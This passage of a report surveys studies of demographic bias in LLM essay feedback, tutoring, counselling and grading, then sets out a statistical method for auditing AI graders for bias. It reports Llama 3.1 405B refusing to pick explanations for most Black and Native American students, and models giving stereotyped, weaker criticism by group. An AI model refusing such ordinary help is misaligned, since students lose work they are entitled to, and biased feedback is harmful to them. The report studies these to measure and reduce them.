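Teachers are more likely to leave a name on an essay than to type in the student's race, so Tan and colleagues repeated the test with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily instead of descriptions. Comments for Black names contained more words from the "Black" list, and names other than White male ones slightly raised the share of words associated with learning disabilities and low motivation. But the effects were smaller and less consistent than those of the descriptions.

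Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found a similar difference outside education. They signalled users' age, gender or race to seven LLMs in six ways and asked for advice or help with writing. Explicit statements generally made more difference than names or earlier chat messages. The choice of cue could also change which groups a model appeared to treat differently, so a test with only names or only labels can mislead.

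Writing style may be a stronger cue than a name. Weeber and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tonneau and others in which dialect and explicit statements had the strongest effects. In Tan and colleagues' data, though, the writers' real characteristics made little difference, and their effects were often about a tenth as large as those of the descriptions.

### Gendered words and stated gender

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) tested the effect of gender in mostly newer models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, a DeepSeek-R1 variant built on Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B. The researchers asked the models for feedback on 600 school essays that mentioned men or women.

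In one experiment, the researchers changed only the essays. They replaced male words with female ones in 300 essays, so that a boy who dreamed of joining the Seagoing Cowboys became a girl who dreamed of joining the Seagoing Cowgirls, and replaced female words with male ones in the other 300. Gendered words made up less than 1% of the text, or about three words in a 400-word essay. The researchers then compared the comments using software that measures how much two texts differ in meaning.

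Changing male words to female ones in essays shifted the comments of all six models by more than chance would explain, with effect sizes of 0.26 to 0.29 SD. Changing female words to male ones did not reliably change any model's comments. Du and colleagues connect this to other evidence that LLMs treat male as the default. But the two changes were tested on different essays, so the asymmetry may come from the essays. A comment on an essay about cowgirls will mention cowgirls, which changes its meaning slightly even if the advice is the same. This repetition should have appeared in both directions, so it can't fully explain the asymmetry.

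In the other experiment, the essays stayed the same and the prompt said that the writer was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. The effect on the comments varied widely:

| Model | Difference between John's and Emily's comments (SD) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1, its Qwen variant and Gemini 2.5 Pro | None detected |

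The experiment changed the name, pronoun and type of school together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Gemini and the DeepSeek models responded differently when gendered words in the essay were swapped, but not when the student's gender was stated. A teacher whose chatbot gives the same comments when told the student is called Emily could therefore still get different comments if the essay is about a girl.

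Du and colleagues read examples and analysed samples of 50 comments per group from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. Comments for female writers or essays with female words had more questions, exclamations and personal pronouns, while comments for male writers or essays with male words used slightly more academic vocabulary. Tan and colleagues also found warmer, more personal comments for girls.

Du and colleagues also report that GPT-4o mini left more choices to boys. John got suggestions such as "You could have used", while Emily got instructions such as "Avoid overly complex sentences". The difference is small, with the measure of language that leaves choices to the student at 28 per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. These averages fit the familiar stereotype less well than the examples do, because if the model were simply taking choices away from girls, Alex should have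 scored about the same as John, not lower than Emily.

### Do the models comment like teachers?

The models match human evaluators most closely when students are described as Black. Like Harber's undergraduates, they gave these writers kinder comments, with more words of praise and fewer such as "unclear". But the undergraduates were lenient only about content, while the models' comments also contained fewer words about spelling and grammar.

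For Hispanic students, the models' comments match human feedback less closely. The teachers Harber studied gave Latino writers more praise and less criticism. The models' comments contained fewer words about claims and evidence, which looks like withheld criticism, but more about English and vocabulary. Human evaluators in these experiments did not correct Latino writers' language more than other writers'.

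The evidence on tone is mixed. Reeves and colleagues found that evaluators openly praised Black writers in language that subtly diminished them. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Warr's team that ChatGPT's feedback was more authoritative when a student's background implied they were a racial minority. In Tan and colleagues' study, where the prompt stated the student's race, "should" became less common for Black students. A model may be gentler when the prompt states a student's race and stricter when it only hints at it, but Warr's and Tan's studies used different models and tasks.

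The simplified advice for students with learning disabilities partly resembles the easier work that the professor offered in Rattan's experiment. But "easier" in the comments sometimes meant making an argument easier for readers to follow, which is often good advice. None of the comments that Tan and colleagues quote includes a statement that the student lacks ability.

Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". That is plausible, but the similarity between the models' comments and teachers' comments doesn't prove that the models learned them from teachers. Words such as "systemic" and "stereotype" sound more like general writing about race than like teachers' margin notes. Training on people's ratings could also have taught the models to withhold criticism, if the raters preferred tactful replies.

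The Gemini and DeepSeek models did not react to stated gender as GPT-4o mini did, which also counts against the idea that general text about boys and girls is enough to produce the bias. Comparing the same model before and after its training on people's ratings would help to identify the source, but neither team did this.

### Choosing and writing explanations

Tutoring leaves more room for bias than commenting on an essay, because the tutor also decides what to teach and how hard to make it. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested nine LLMs as tutors, focusing mainly on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 27 student descriptions covering race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income.

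In one task, the model read several explanations of the same subject at different levels and chose the best one for the student described. In the other, it wrote its own explanation, and the researchers estimated the text's US school grade level from word and sentence length. They counted differences in both directions as bias, because an explanation that is too easy can hold a student back and one that is too hard can be difficult to follow.

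Income made the largest difference on average, while race and sex made the smallest. Gaps within the disability group were also among the widest. The direction of the bias depended on the task. When GPT-4o chose between news articles, it gave female students easier ones than male students, and disabled students harder ones than non-disabled students. When it wrote the explanations itself, it followed the usual stereotype about disabled students instead. All three main models followed stereotypes about disability, income and national origin when writing.

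The explanations differed in content as well as difficulty. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student using an example of swapping apples and oranges, but suggested that a high-income student might be involved in international business. It told a Christian student that plumbing was a way to look after God's resources. All the models often replied in Spanish to students described as Hispanic, although the prompt was in English. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation in more than 90% of cases for Black and Native American students and in fewer than 20% for everyone else. These refusals leave students without an explanation, though they may be meant to avoid stereotyping.

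The prompts called for an explanation suited to the student's "experience and prior knowledge" but identified the student only by a label. A careful tutor would have asked what the student already knew, but the tasks didn't allow that. Weissburg and colleagues compare this to a first meeting between a student and a tutor. The study's main measures are standardised, so they show which labels mattered most but not how many school grades apart the explanations were.

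### Tutors in conversation

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested AI tutors over whole conversations. The tutors were GPT-5-mini and four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, a version of that Qwen model further trained for teaching, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Another LLM played a struggling, unmotivated student who often asked for the answer. They worked through questions in maths, physics and chemistry, for up to ten turns each. The simulated student received the same instructions every time, while the tutor's prompt gave one fact about the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income.

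A separate LLM then judged every tutor turn. It recorded whether the tutor recognised the student's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the student with something to do, and softened its corrections. Its judgements agreed closely with those of three human annotators on a sample of 180 turns.

The researchers measured each gap on a scale from 0, where neither group did better overall, to 1, where every difference favoured the same group. They treated 0.10 as the smallest gap worth noticing. First language and immigration produced the largest gaps, mostly in physics. Averaged over the five teaching behaviours, the first-language gap in physics was 0.28 for the DeepSeek model and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini. Gaps by gender and income were generally smaller.

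Some of the smaller gaps are probably noise. Zhao and colleagues report the size of each gap without its direction, so chance differences don't cancel out when averaged. GPT-5-mini answered only 150 physics questions, and chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 0.08 in a comparison of that size. The first-language gaps are well above this, but many of the others aren't. Without the direction, readers also can't tell whether the tutors explained more or less to English learners.

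Names alone also produced gaps. Llama 3.1 8B, which barely reacted to labels, had a gap of 0.21 in one subject when the names, such as Michael and Ji-Yoon, differed in both gender and ethnicity. GPT-5-mini reacted less to names than to labels. Extra training in teaching didn't remove the bias. In physics, it narrowed Qwen's gap in the tone of corrections from 0.29 to 0.16 but widened the gap in recognising mistakes from 0.15 to 0.21. It also widened the first-language gap in all three subjects.

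AI tutors may challenge some students too little even when they know nothing about them. *TutorMoments-Preview*, a dataset of 462 tutoring transcripts with teachers' notes on key moments, reports early evidence that LLMs given minimal instructions often help too much and rarely push for rigour. A tutor that asks little of an English learner therefore isn't necessarily biased, because it may ask little of everyone.

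### What happens when a tutor keeps a record

Many tutoring systems now store information about a student and use it in later sessions. This could reduce stereotyping, because a tutor with evidence of what a student can do has less need to guess from the student's identity, but it could also make a mistaken assumption about the student permanent.

The best evidence that information helps comes from school counselling. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz et al., 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on multiple-choice questions about fictional students. One question was whether a student should aim for a good university or go straight to work. The models gave 243,000 answers on four-point scales. The study compared answers about each student given a sociodemographic label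 with answers about one described only as "a student".

When the case contained little more than a label, the models rated low-income students 0.59 points lower on graduation planning and affluent students 0.39 points higher. Across all labels, the gap averaged 0.19 when descriptions were vague and 0.07 when they included concrete figures such as grades and attendance. This fits the statistical discrimination that Hanna and Linden saw in human graders.

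Not every model fitted the pattern. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students differently from the unlabelled student when it had figures. GPT-5.2 showed little bias to begin with, and only one of the 14 labels, "working-class", had a statistically significant effect on its answers. Some results also ran against human bias. Black girls got higher college recommendations than the unlabelled student, which Adamczyk and colleagues think is probably because training overcorrected. GPT-5.2's results suggest that these biases may be avoidable, although choosing from four options tests much less than writing a comment or teaching a lesson.

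A stored history is useful only if the tutor interprets it correctly. *RegulaTutor* (2026), which introduces a tutoring system designed for long histories, points out that repeated errors show that a student is having difficulty but not which kind of help they need. The tutor might need to explain the concept again, break the procedure into steps or ask the student to check their own reasoning. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) argues that LLMs alone don't keep an accurate, explicit record of what a student knows over time. A long transcript is a poor substitute because the model must infer what the student knows from it again in every session.

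Evidence that memory can spread bias comes from general assistants, not tutors. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 exchanges with six LLMs that had long-term memory. Some of the user's messages contained subtle prejudice, such as blaming a setback on a group's supposed traits. The models' decisions became more biased over time, including about groups the messages hadn't mentioned. Instructing the models to be fair helped only slightly and briefly. Labelling biased exchanges before the system stored them cut the build-up by more than half.

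If a tutor's memory works the same way, a teacher's passing remark that a girl's immigrant parents "don't push her" could influence the tutor's advice months later. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that LLMs answered standard questions about other people's emotions differently depending on the user's stored profile, and that the differences favoured privileged users. The profile should have been irrelevant, because the questions weren't about the user.

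### Good teaching or stereotyping?

A tutor need not treat every student alike. Good teachers adapt to their students, and many educators argue that students are more engaged when their backgrounds are acknowledged. Tan and colleagues write that adapting comments to students may be better than "pedagogical 'blindness'", as long as the approach is explicit and someone is accountable for it. Weissburg and colleagues note that students, especially those from marginalised groups, tend to do better with a teacher they can relate to, but they leave open when relatable teaching becomes stereotyping.

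Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, argues that a teacher who knows a student may reasonably lead with encouragement or concentrate on grammar, while the models apply the same pattern to everyone with the same label. This is a good distinction, but it slightly idealizes teachers, since those in Harber's study also adapted their comments to a student's race without knowing the student.

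Suppose a school's records list an eighth-grader as an English learner. In her letter about community service, she leaves out "the" in several places and claims, without giving a reason, that volunteering improves grades. The two sides would disagree about an AI tool that corrects every missing "the" but doesn't address the claim.

There is an argument for the tool's choice. The student is learning English and needs to be taught how articles work, while most native speakers don't. Knowing that she is an English learner also helps the tool interpret her errors, because a missing "the" is probably a slip in a native speaker's essay but may mean that a learner doesn't know the rule. A student can act on only so many comments at once, so if her English were too weak for a reader to follow the letter, language would have to come first.

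But the unsupported claim is a weakness no matter who wrote the letter, and not mentioning it deprives her of advice a classmate would get. In Tan and colleagues' test, the essays were identical, so the label was the only new evidence the models had about the student's English. Some corrections had little to do with learning a second language. GPT-4o reminded one supposed English learner to capitalise "I", which many native speakers also fail to do. The label also covers both students who arrived last month and students who are nearly fluent.

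The tool can reasonably explain articles more fully because of the label, but it shouldn't drop the comment on the argument. If the student's English obscures her meaning, that will be clear from the letter, and the tool should start with language for any student who writes that way. The models' real comments were less extreme than this example. They shifted towards grammar and away from argument, but the word counts don't measure how often a student would get only grammar corrections.

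By the same reasoning, tutors have less justification for adjusting comments to a student's race. Whether a paragraph needs evidence doesn't depend on whether its writer is Black or Asian, so race shouldn't change the criticism. A tutor has reason to discuss a student's community if she writes about it, but not just because her record lists her as Black. Learning disabilities fall in between. Some students need shorter instructions or help with long sentences, but the label covers many different difficulties, and a student who struggles with spelling may have no trouble following a complex argument.

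Students could better judge how AI feedback adapts to their identity if they could see the adaptation. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots made racially stereotyped recommendations whether users revealed their identity on purpose or by accident, and that the replies didn't disclose that identity had influenced them. An English learner who gets only grammar corrections, and doesn't know the feedback was adapted to her, may conclude that her argument is fine.

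*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) recommends letting students see and change the profile that a tutor uses for them. Students could then remove outdated labels, but this wouldn't guarantee better teaching, because the style they prefer may not be the one that helps them learn most. For example, a student might choose grammar corrections because they are quick to make. The paper therefore recommends combining students' preferences with measures of what they learn.

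## How should AI scores be audited for bias?

Many of the tests described so far relied on one pair of texts, one run of the model or one human score per essay. Each of these shortcuts can make a fair grader look biased or hide a real bias. A sound audit combines a counterfactual test with a benchmark comparison. In order, the auditor should:

1. Fix the product, model version and prompt as schools use them.
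2. Choose real student work from every score level.
3. Have the grader mark each piece under different identity cues.
4. Have it mark unchanged work again, to measure random variation.
5. Compare its errors by group against several human raters who mark blind.
6. Repeat the audit after every model update.

### Fixing the product, version and prompt

Two AI graders' scores can correlate about equally well with human scores even when their marks are very different. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below the human scores and Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above them, yet their correlations with the human scores were similar (0.53 and 0.50). Asking for one overall score in the prompt instead of five separate ones also moved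 some models' marks by as much as 0.79 SD.

An audit of "Claude" or "ChatGPT" in general is of little use to a school. The auditor has to send essays through the product that teachers use, with the same rubric, settings and file format, and record the exact model version. In Popov's test of filenames, even uploading a file instead of pasting its text changed the marks.

A setting called temperature controls how much an LLM's replies vary from run to run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to get steadier scores unless the low setting is the one under study. Suppose an LLM grader gives an essay a 4 instead of a 3 on 52% of runs under one name and on 48% under another. The average gap is 0.04 points. At the lowest temperature, the grader always gives its most likely score, so the essay gets a 4 under the first name and a 3 under the second, and the gap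 grows to a full point. If the percentages were 90 and 60, the real gap of 0.3 points would disappear, because the essay would always get a 4 under both names.

### Choosing the student work

An audit needs enough essays at both ends of the scale, because human bias appeared on weak work in the British experiment and on the best work in Finland. A random sample consists mostly of middling essays. For their test of typos and reading level, Walsh and Ivan divided the scale into ten equal bands and sampled up to two answers per band for each of 30 questions.

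A sample like this contains more very strong and very weak work than a normal class produces. The auditor should report the results at each score level, then average them, weighting each level by how common it is in real classes.

The essays should also come from many assignments. Essays on one topic resemble each other, so 500 of them carry less information than 500 essays on varied topics. Miller describes a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Treating those questions as independent made the result look about three times as precise as it was.

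### Making the pairs

For a name or a label, making a pair is simple. The auditor changes only the cue and sends each version in a fresh conversation. Both versions should carry a cue, because adding any description of the student can raise the score. The basic measure is the mean paired difference:

*mean paired difference = sum of (score under cue B − score under cue A) ÷ number of essays*

A result of −0.1 means cue B lowers a student's score by a tenth of a point on average. The measure can't detect a penalty for features of the writing that are the same in both versions, such as missing articles. It can also miss penalties on some essays that are offset by bonuses on others.

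To test whether an AI grader penalizes dialect or second-language phrasing, auditors have to change the writing itself, and the altered essays may not resemble anything a student would write. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which uses LLMs to write job applications for testing hiring software, warns that an LLM asked to insert a demographic cue may insert a stereotype. It recommends that people review a sample of the generated applications or compare them with hand-written ones.

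It is probably safer to start with essays by real English learners and have a teacher correct only the features that the rubric doesn't assess. Human raters who don't know which version they are reading should then mark both for content. If they also score the corrected version higher, the corrections may have made the argument clearer, and the auditor can't treat the whole gap between the AI's scores for the two versions as bias.

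### Random variation and sample size

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a shift of 0.1 points on a 1-to-6 scale, and the paired differences have an SD of 0.8. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Miller's formula then gives the number of pairs:

*n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD of the paired differences ÷ smallest shift to detect)²*

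The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and the 0.84 the chance of detection. Their sum is 2.8, so the audit needs (2.8 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1)², or about 502 pairs. Detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many.

With only 20 essays, the smallest shift the test could reliably detect is half a point. A real penalty of 0.1 points would reach statistical significance less than one time in ten, and the measured gap would then be at least 0.35, more than three times the true one. Finding no significant bias in 20 essays is therefore almost no evidence of fairness. Twenty essays can still reveal a very large effect, such as the penalty of nearly two points for informal language in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*.

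Part of the 0.8 is random variation between runs, which can be large. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had LLMs rate the same material repeatedly. On one benchmark of chatbot replies, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61% of cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of test questions.

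To measure the noise, the auditor has the grader mark the same essay under the same cue several times. Suppose these repeated marks have an SD of 0.5, or a variance of 0.25. Each of the two versions adds that variance to the paired difference, so noise accounts for 0.5 of its variance. The total variance of the paired differences is 0.8², or 0.64, so the remaining 0.14 reflects real differences in how the cue affects different essays.

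If the grader marks each version five times and the auditor averages the marks, the random part falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the total to 0.24. The audit then needs about 188 essays instead of 502. It needs 1,880 marks instead of 1,004, but marks are cheap. Sunkavalli made 110,571 requests to LLMs for about $460. Even with unlimited reruns, the auditor would need about 110 essays, because rerunning can't show how the cue affects essays outside the sample.

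The auditor can also use the reruns to check the audit itself, by splitting the marks for unchanged essays into two arbitrary halves and comparing them as if they had different cues. If the analysis finds a "bias" between the halves much more than 5% of the time, the analysis is flawed. Averaging the reruns makes the marks steadier but not more accurate. As Sunkavalli points out, the grader may still be too harsh.

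### Which groups, and how many comparisons?

A counterfactual test can have the grader mark the same essay many times, with the student described differently each time. Two genders, four ethnic groups, two language backgrounds and two income levels make 32 combinations, so covering them all for 502 essays takes about 16,000 marks.

The benchmark comparison needs far more essays, because each student belongs to only one combination and each combination needs its own essays. If the AI errors also have an SD of 0.8, detecting a 0.1-point gap between two groups takes about 1,004 essays from each. Covering 32 combinations would take over 32,000 human-scored essays, more than the whole PERSUADE corpus. Yang and colleagues' sample had 26 essays by non-native speakers on one topic, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 0.45 points or more.

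An auditor has to choose which groups to test, and should start with English learners and poorer students because the evidence gives some reason to expect bias against them. The photograph study of maths comments found different results for Black girls and Black boys, which suggests that some combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender, should also be tested separately.

Testing more groups produces more false alarms, so the auditor has to correct for the number of comparisons. Kwako and Ormerod used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value below its limit counts as a finding, and so do all the smaller ones.

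Suppose five of ten comparisons give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.03, and the other five give p-values above 0.2. The limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the first four count as findings and the fifth doesn't. A stricter method, which applies the 0.005 limit to every test, would keep only two.

Stricter correction for multiple comparisons produces fewer false findings of bias but misses more real biases that harm students. A reasonable compromise is to choose a few main comparisons before seeing any data, correct for those, and treat any other differences as leads to test on new essays.

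An auditor who finds no significant gap needs the margin of error before concluding that the grader is fair. With 502 pairs and an SD of 0.8, the margin is 0.07 points either way, so a measured gap of 0.02 makes a true gap of 0.1 unlikely. With 20 pairs, the margin is more than 0.35 points, and the same measured gap would rule out very little.

### Measuring errors by group

For the benchmark comparison, let *S* be the AI score and *H* the human score, ideally the average score from several blind raters. Three of the five common measures come from *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019). These three use R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a regression explains with others, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

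The table applies all five to the four-essay example from the start, in which the AI matched the human scores of 5 and 3 for native speakers but marked English learners one point lower.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result in the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised mean difference (SMD) by group | Convert each *S* and *H* to SDs above or below its overall average, then average (*S* − *H*) within the group | +0.45 for native speakers, −0.45 for English learners | Equal harshness to everyone |
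| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) by group | 1 − (average of (*S* − *H*)² for the real pairs ÷ average of (*S* − *H*)² over all possible pairings in the group) | 1.00 for native speakers, 0.67 for English learners | Whether scores are too high or too low |
| Overall score accuracy (OSA) | R² from predicting (*S* − *H*)² from group | 1 | Whether scores are too high or too low |
| Overall score difference (OSD) | R² from predicting (*S* − *H*) from group | 1 | Errors that cancel out within a group |
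| Conditional score difference (CSD) | R² from predicting (*S* − *H*) from *H* and group, minus R² from *H* alone | 1 | Bias that the human raters share |

All the measures detect this bias because it is large and uniform, but in practice they often disagree. Loukina and colleagues at ETS showed why by creating scorers whose fairness they already knew. They used human scores from 1 to 4 for spoken English answers by speakers of six different native languages.

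One simulated scorer copied the human score with some random noise and had no information about anyone's language. Its scores still had a standardized mean difference (SMD) of −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers, which would make it look biased against German speakers. The gaps arose because German speakers had the highest human average (3.35) and Japanese speakers the lowest (2.29), and noisy scoring pulls both averages towards the middle. When the researchers compared groups with the same mix of human scores, the gaps fell below 0.02.

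Another invented scorer ignored the answers and predicted each score from the person's home country and the country where they took the test. By OSD it looked almost perfectly fair, with an R² of 0.002, because it gave each group roughly its average score and the errors cancelled out. The bias showed up in CSD, with an R² of 0.207, because strong speakers from low-scoring countries got much lower scores than equally strong speakers from high-scoring ones.

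The measures can give opposite results about which group benefits. Loukina and colleagues found that a real speech-scoring system scored German speakers 0.11 points too low relative to Spanish speakers in the overall comparison, but 0.16 points too high when they compared speakers with the same human score. An auditor should report both figures, because the first shows whether a group's average would fall if the software replaced human raters, and the second shows whether equally good speakers get equal scores.

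CSD assumes that the human score is exact, so luck in a single rater's score can distort CSD, as in the XLNet results. Using a second rater can avoid this problem. Sunkavalli grouped essays by one rater's score and measured the AI errors against the other rater's, to check whether models treated strong and weak essays differently. The same method should work for student groups, because luck in the first rater's score doesn't affect the second's.

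R² doesn't show the direction of the bias, and it can be tiny when the affected group is small. If a grader takes half a point off the scores of 5% of students, and its errors otherwise have an SD of 0.8, OSD is less than 0.02. The auditor should also report each group's gap in points. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) adds a measure on that scale, the difference between groups in the average size of the error.

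QWK by group also needs care because it depends on how widely a group's scores vary. Suppose a grader's average squared error is 0.5 for two groups, and its average score matches the human average in each. If the AI and human scores both have a variance of 1.5 in one group and 0.75 in the other, the QWKs are 0.83 and 0.67. Only the first meets the usual minimum of 0.70, although the grader is equally accurate for both groups. Comparing each group's QWK with the agreement between two human raters on that group's essays is more informative than applying the same minimum to both.

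Auditors should also publish their formulas, since researchers use the same names for different measures. Huang and Wilson calculated OSD from the size of the error, ignoring its sign, so their version can't show whether English learners' scores were too high or too low. The chatbots they tested passed on OSA and OSD but not on CSD.

### What gap is too large?

Testing organisations mostly use tolerance levels from a 2012 article by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021), a brief from the testing company ACT, lists three of them: an average gap between AI and human scores of at most 0.15 SD, a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of at least 0.70, and a QWK no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters. Loukina and colleagues cite a stricter limit from the same article, 0.10 SD, for the gap within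 a single group. A larger gap is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove bias.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) confirm in an ETS study, *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, that the thresholds for scoring systems as a whole are widely used. They explain that a correlation of 0.70 means the AI score accounts for roughly half the variation in human scores. This threshold is a convention for deciding whether a scoring system is usable, and meeting it is little evidence that the system is fair.

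Even the group limit is loose compared with the biases found in people. The caste penalty in India and the gap for immigrant students in Finland were both below 0.10 SD, so an AI grader that reproduced either bias exactly could pass. Yet *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) reports that organisations typically publish only the SMD for each group.

These sources give no comparable agreed levels for the three regression measures. Loukina and colleagues describe a bias with R² values of 0.017 and 0.062 as small, while Wilkens and colleagues use the same word for values of 0.11 to 0.20. An auditor should choose the largest acceptable gap in points before the test, based on how a gap of that size would affect students' grades.

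### When human raters disagree

If raters disagree more about one group's essays, the AI will seem less accurate for that group even if it isn't. Casabianca and colleagues describe a correction that measures the AI against the rater true score, the average an essay would get from an unlimited number of raters:

*error against the true score = average of (S − H)² − the raters' own error variance*

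To estimate the raters' error variance, the auditor takes half the average squared difference between two independent raters' scores. Suppose the AI's average squared error is 0.60 for native speakers and 0.80 for English learners, and the raters' error variances are 0.25 and 0.45. Subtracting each group's rater error variance from the AI's error leaves 0.35 for both groups, so the whole gap came from the human raters.

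The proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) is 1 minus the ratio of the corrected error to the variance of the true scores. Casabianca and colleagues found one test question on which the AI's QWK was 0.86 and its SMD was 0.01, both well within tolerance, but its PRMSE was only 0.25, which indicates poor predictions. They note that PRMSE has no accepted minimum yet.

When raters disagree about what the rubric means, the people responsible for the assessment have to decide which reading they intend, and the raters should then mark the disputed essays again. More raters and better statistics can't settle this kind of disagreement. If one rater takes marks off for dialect and another doesn't, averaging their scores mixes two rules. Until the essays are marked again, the auditor should report results on them separately, because a gap there may only show which rater the AI resembles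 more.

### Passing on average, failing at the pass mark

A grader can meet every tolerance level and still fail more students from one group. Suppose the pass mark is 4 out of 6, and a grader marks the same 1,000 essays twice, once under label A and once under label B. Human raters agree with every score under label A. Under label B, 60 essays rise from 2 to 3 and 60 drop from 4 to 3, so the average score is unchanged but 60 more essays fail.

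| Score | Essays under label A | Essays under label B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 90 |
| 3 | 200 | 320 |
| 4 | 300 | 240 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 |
| **Average score** | **3.75** | **3.75** |
| **Passes** | **600** | **540** |

The mean paired difference is zero, and the QWK between the label B scores and the human scores is 0.97. But one in ten students who would pass under label A fails under label B, and the essays that gained a point under label B still fail.

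To find this, the auditor counts the essays that pass under one label and fail under the other. If the label made no difference, about as many essays would change in each direction. Here all 60 changes go against label B, which could not plausibly be chance. This is McNemar's test, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends it for paired results with only two outcomes. The audit needs extra essays near the pass/fail boundary, since essays far from it rarely change result. If schools mark each essay only once, the auditor should count passes in single runs, because averaging reruns hides how often chance decides the result.

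Another reason to focus on the middle of the scale is that automated scoring errors are concentrated on partly correct answers, according to *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026). If the pass mark lies in that range and one group has more students near it, that group will get more wrong results even if the grader treats every answer alike.

Adjusting a model's average score doesn't solve the problem. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed under human scoring but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct the model's average harshness. Wrong fails dropped to 10% of essays, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong.

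*Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) shows how to report such errors by their effect on students' grades. Its system for reading handwritten exam answers wrongly took points off at 14 of 3,141 answer positions. When the researchers converted points into grades, 3 of the 61 exams got a worse grade and 4 got a better one. With a different prompt, 12 got a worse grade and none got a better one. A bias audit would count these grade changes separately for each group of students.

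### Repeating the audit after updates

A model update can shift marks more than most of the biases an audit looks for. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark changed in all of them. Updating from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133 points out of 1,000, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. Updating from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125 points, and updating from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 19.

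More recent tests of LLMs that judge research show similar jumps. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), the share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers.

Comparing only average scores can miss an important change between model versions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had two versions of Mistral Small score the same research proposals. The newer version was somewhat more lenient on average, but the bigger problem was that 93% of its scores were the same number. More than half of the proposals in the top 30% were different between the two versions.

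Re-marking a small set of essays can catch large shifts in an AI grader's scores. Sunkavalli found that marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five changes, while the smallest change needed about 100 essays. Twenty essays were enough for the other four because those shifts were at least about two-thirds of the standard deviation (SD) of the paired differences. A 0.1-point bias with an SD of 0.8 is only an eighth of an SD, so detecting it would take far more essays.

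But this alarm shows only whether marks have moved overall. The gap between groups could change while the average stays the same, so each new version should be tested on the full set of counterfactual pairs and compared with human raters again. Between updates, regular re-marking can reveal a change that the company hasn't announced.

Texas runs the benchmark comparison continuously for its state tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), a trained scoring engine marked about 9.7 million answers, and human raters who couldn't see its scores marked a random sample of about 10%. Staff monitored the results for each question daily, and the report breaks down agreement by student group. The sample is large enough to study even fairly small groups, but the comparison doesn't include a counterfactual test.

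Updates to an AI grader also create score gaps unrelated to students' identity. If a new version arrives halfway through a marking period, essays marked before and after it are held to different standards. If one school marks in the first week and another in the third, the difference will look like bias against one school's students. Sunkavalli removed a false drop of 133 points by using the same 100 human-marked essays to adjust each version's scores. Schools need to make this adjustment before comparing marks from different versions.

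## How should AI written comments be audited for bias?

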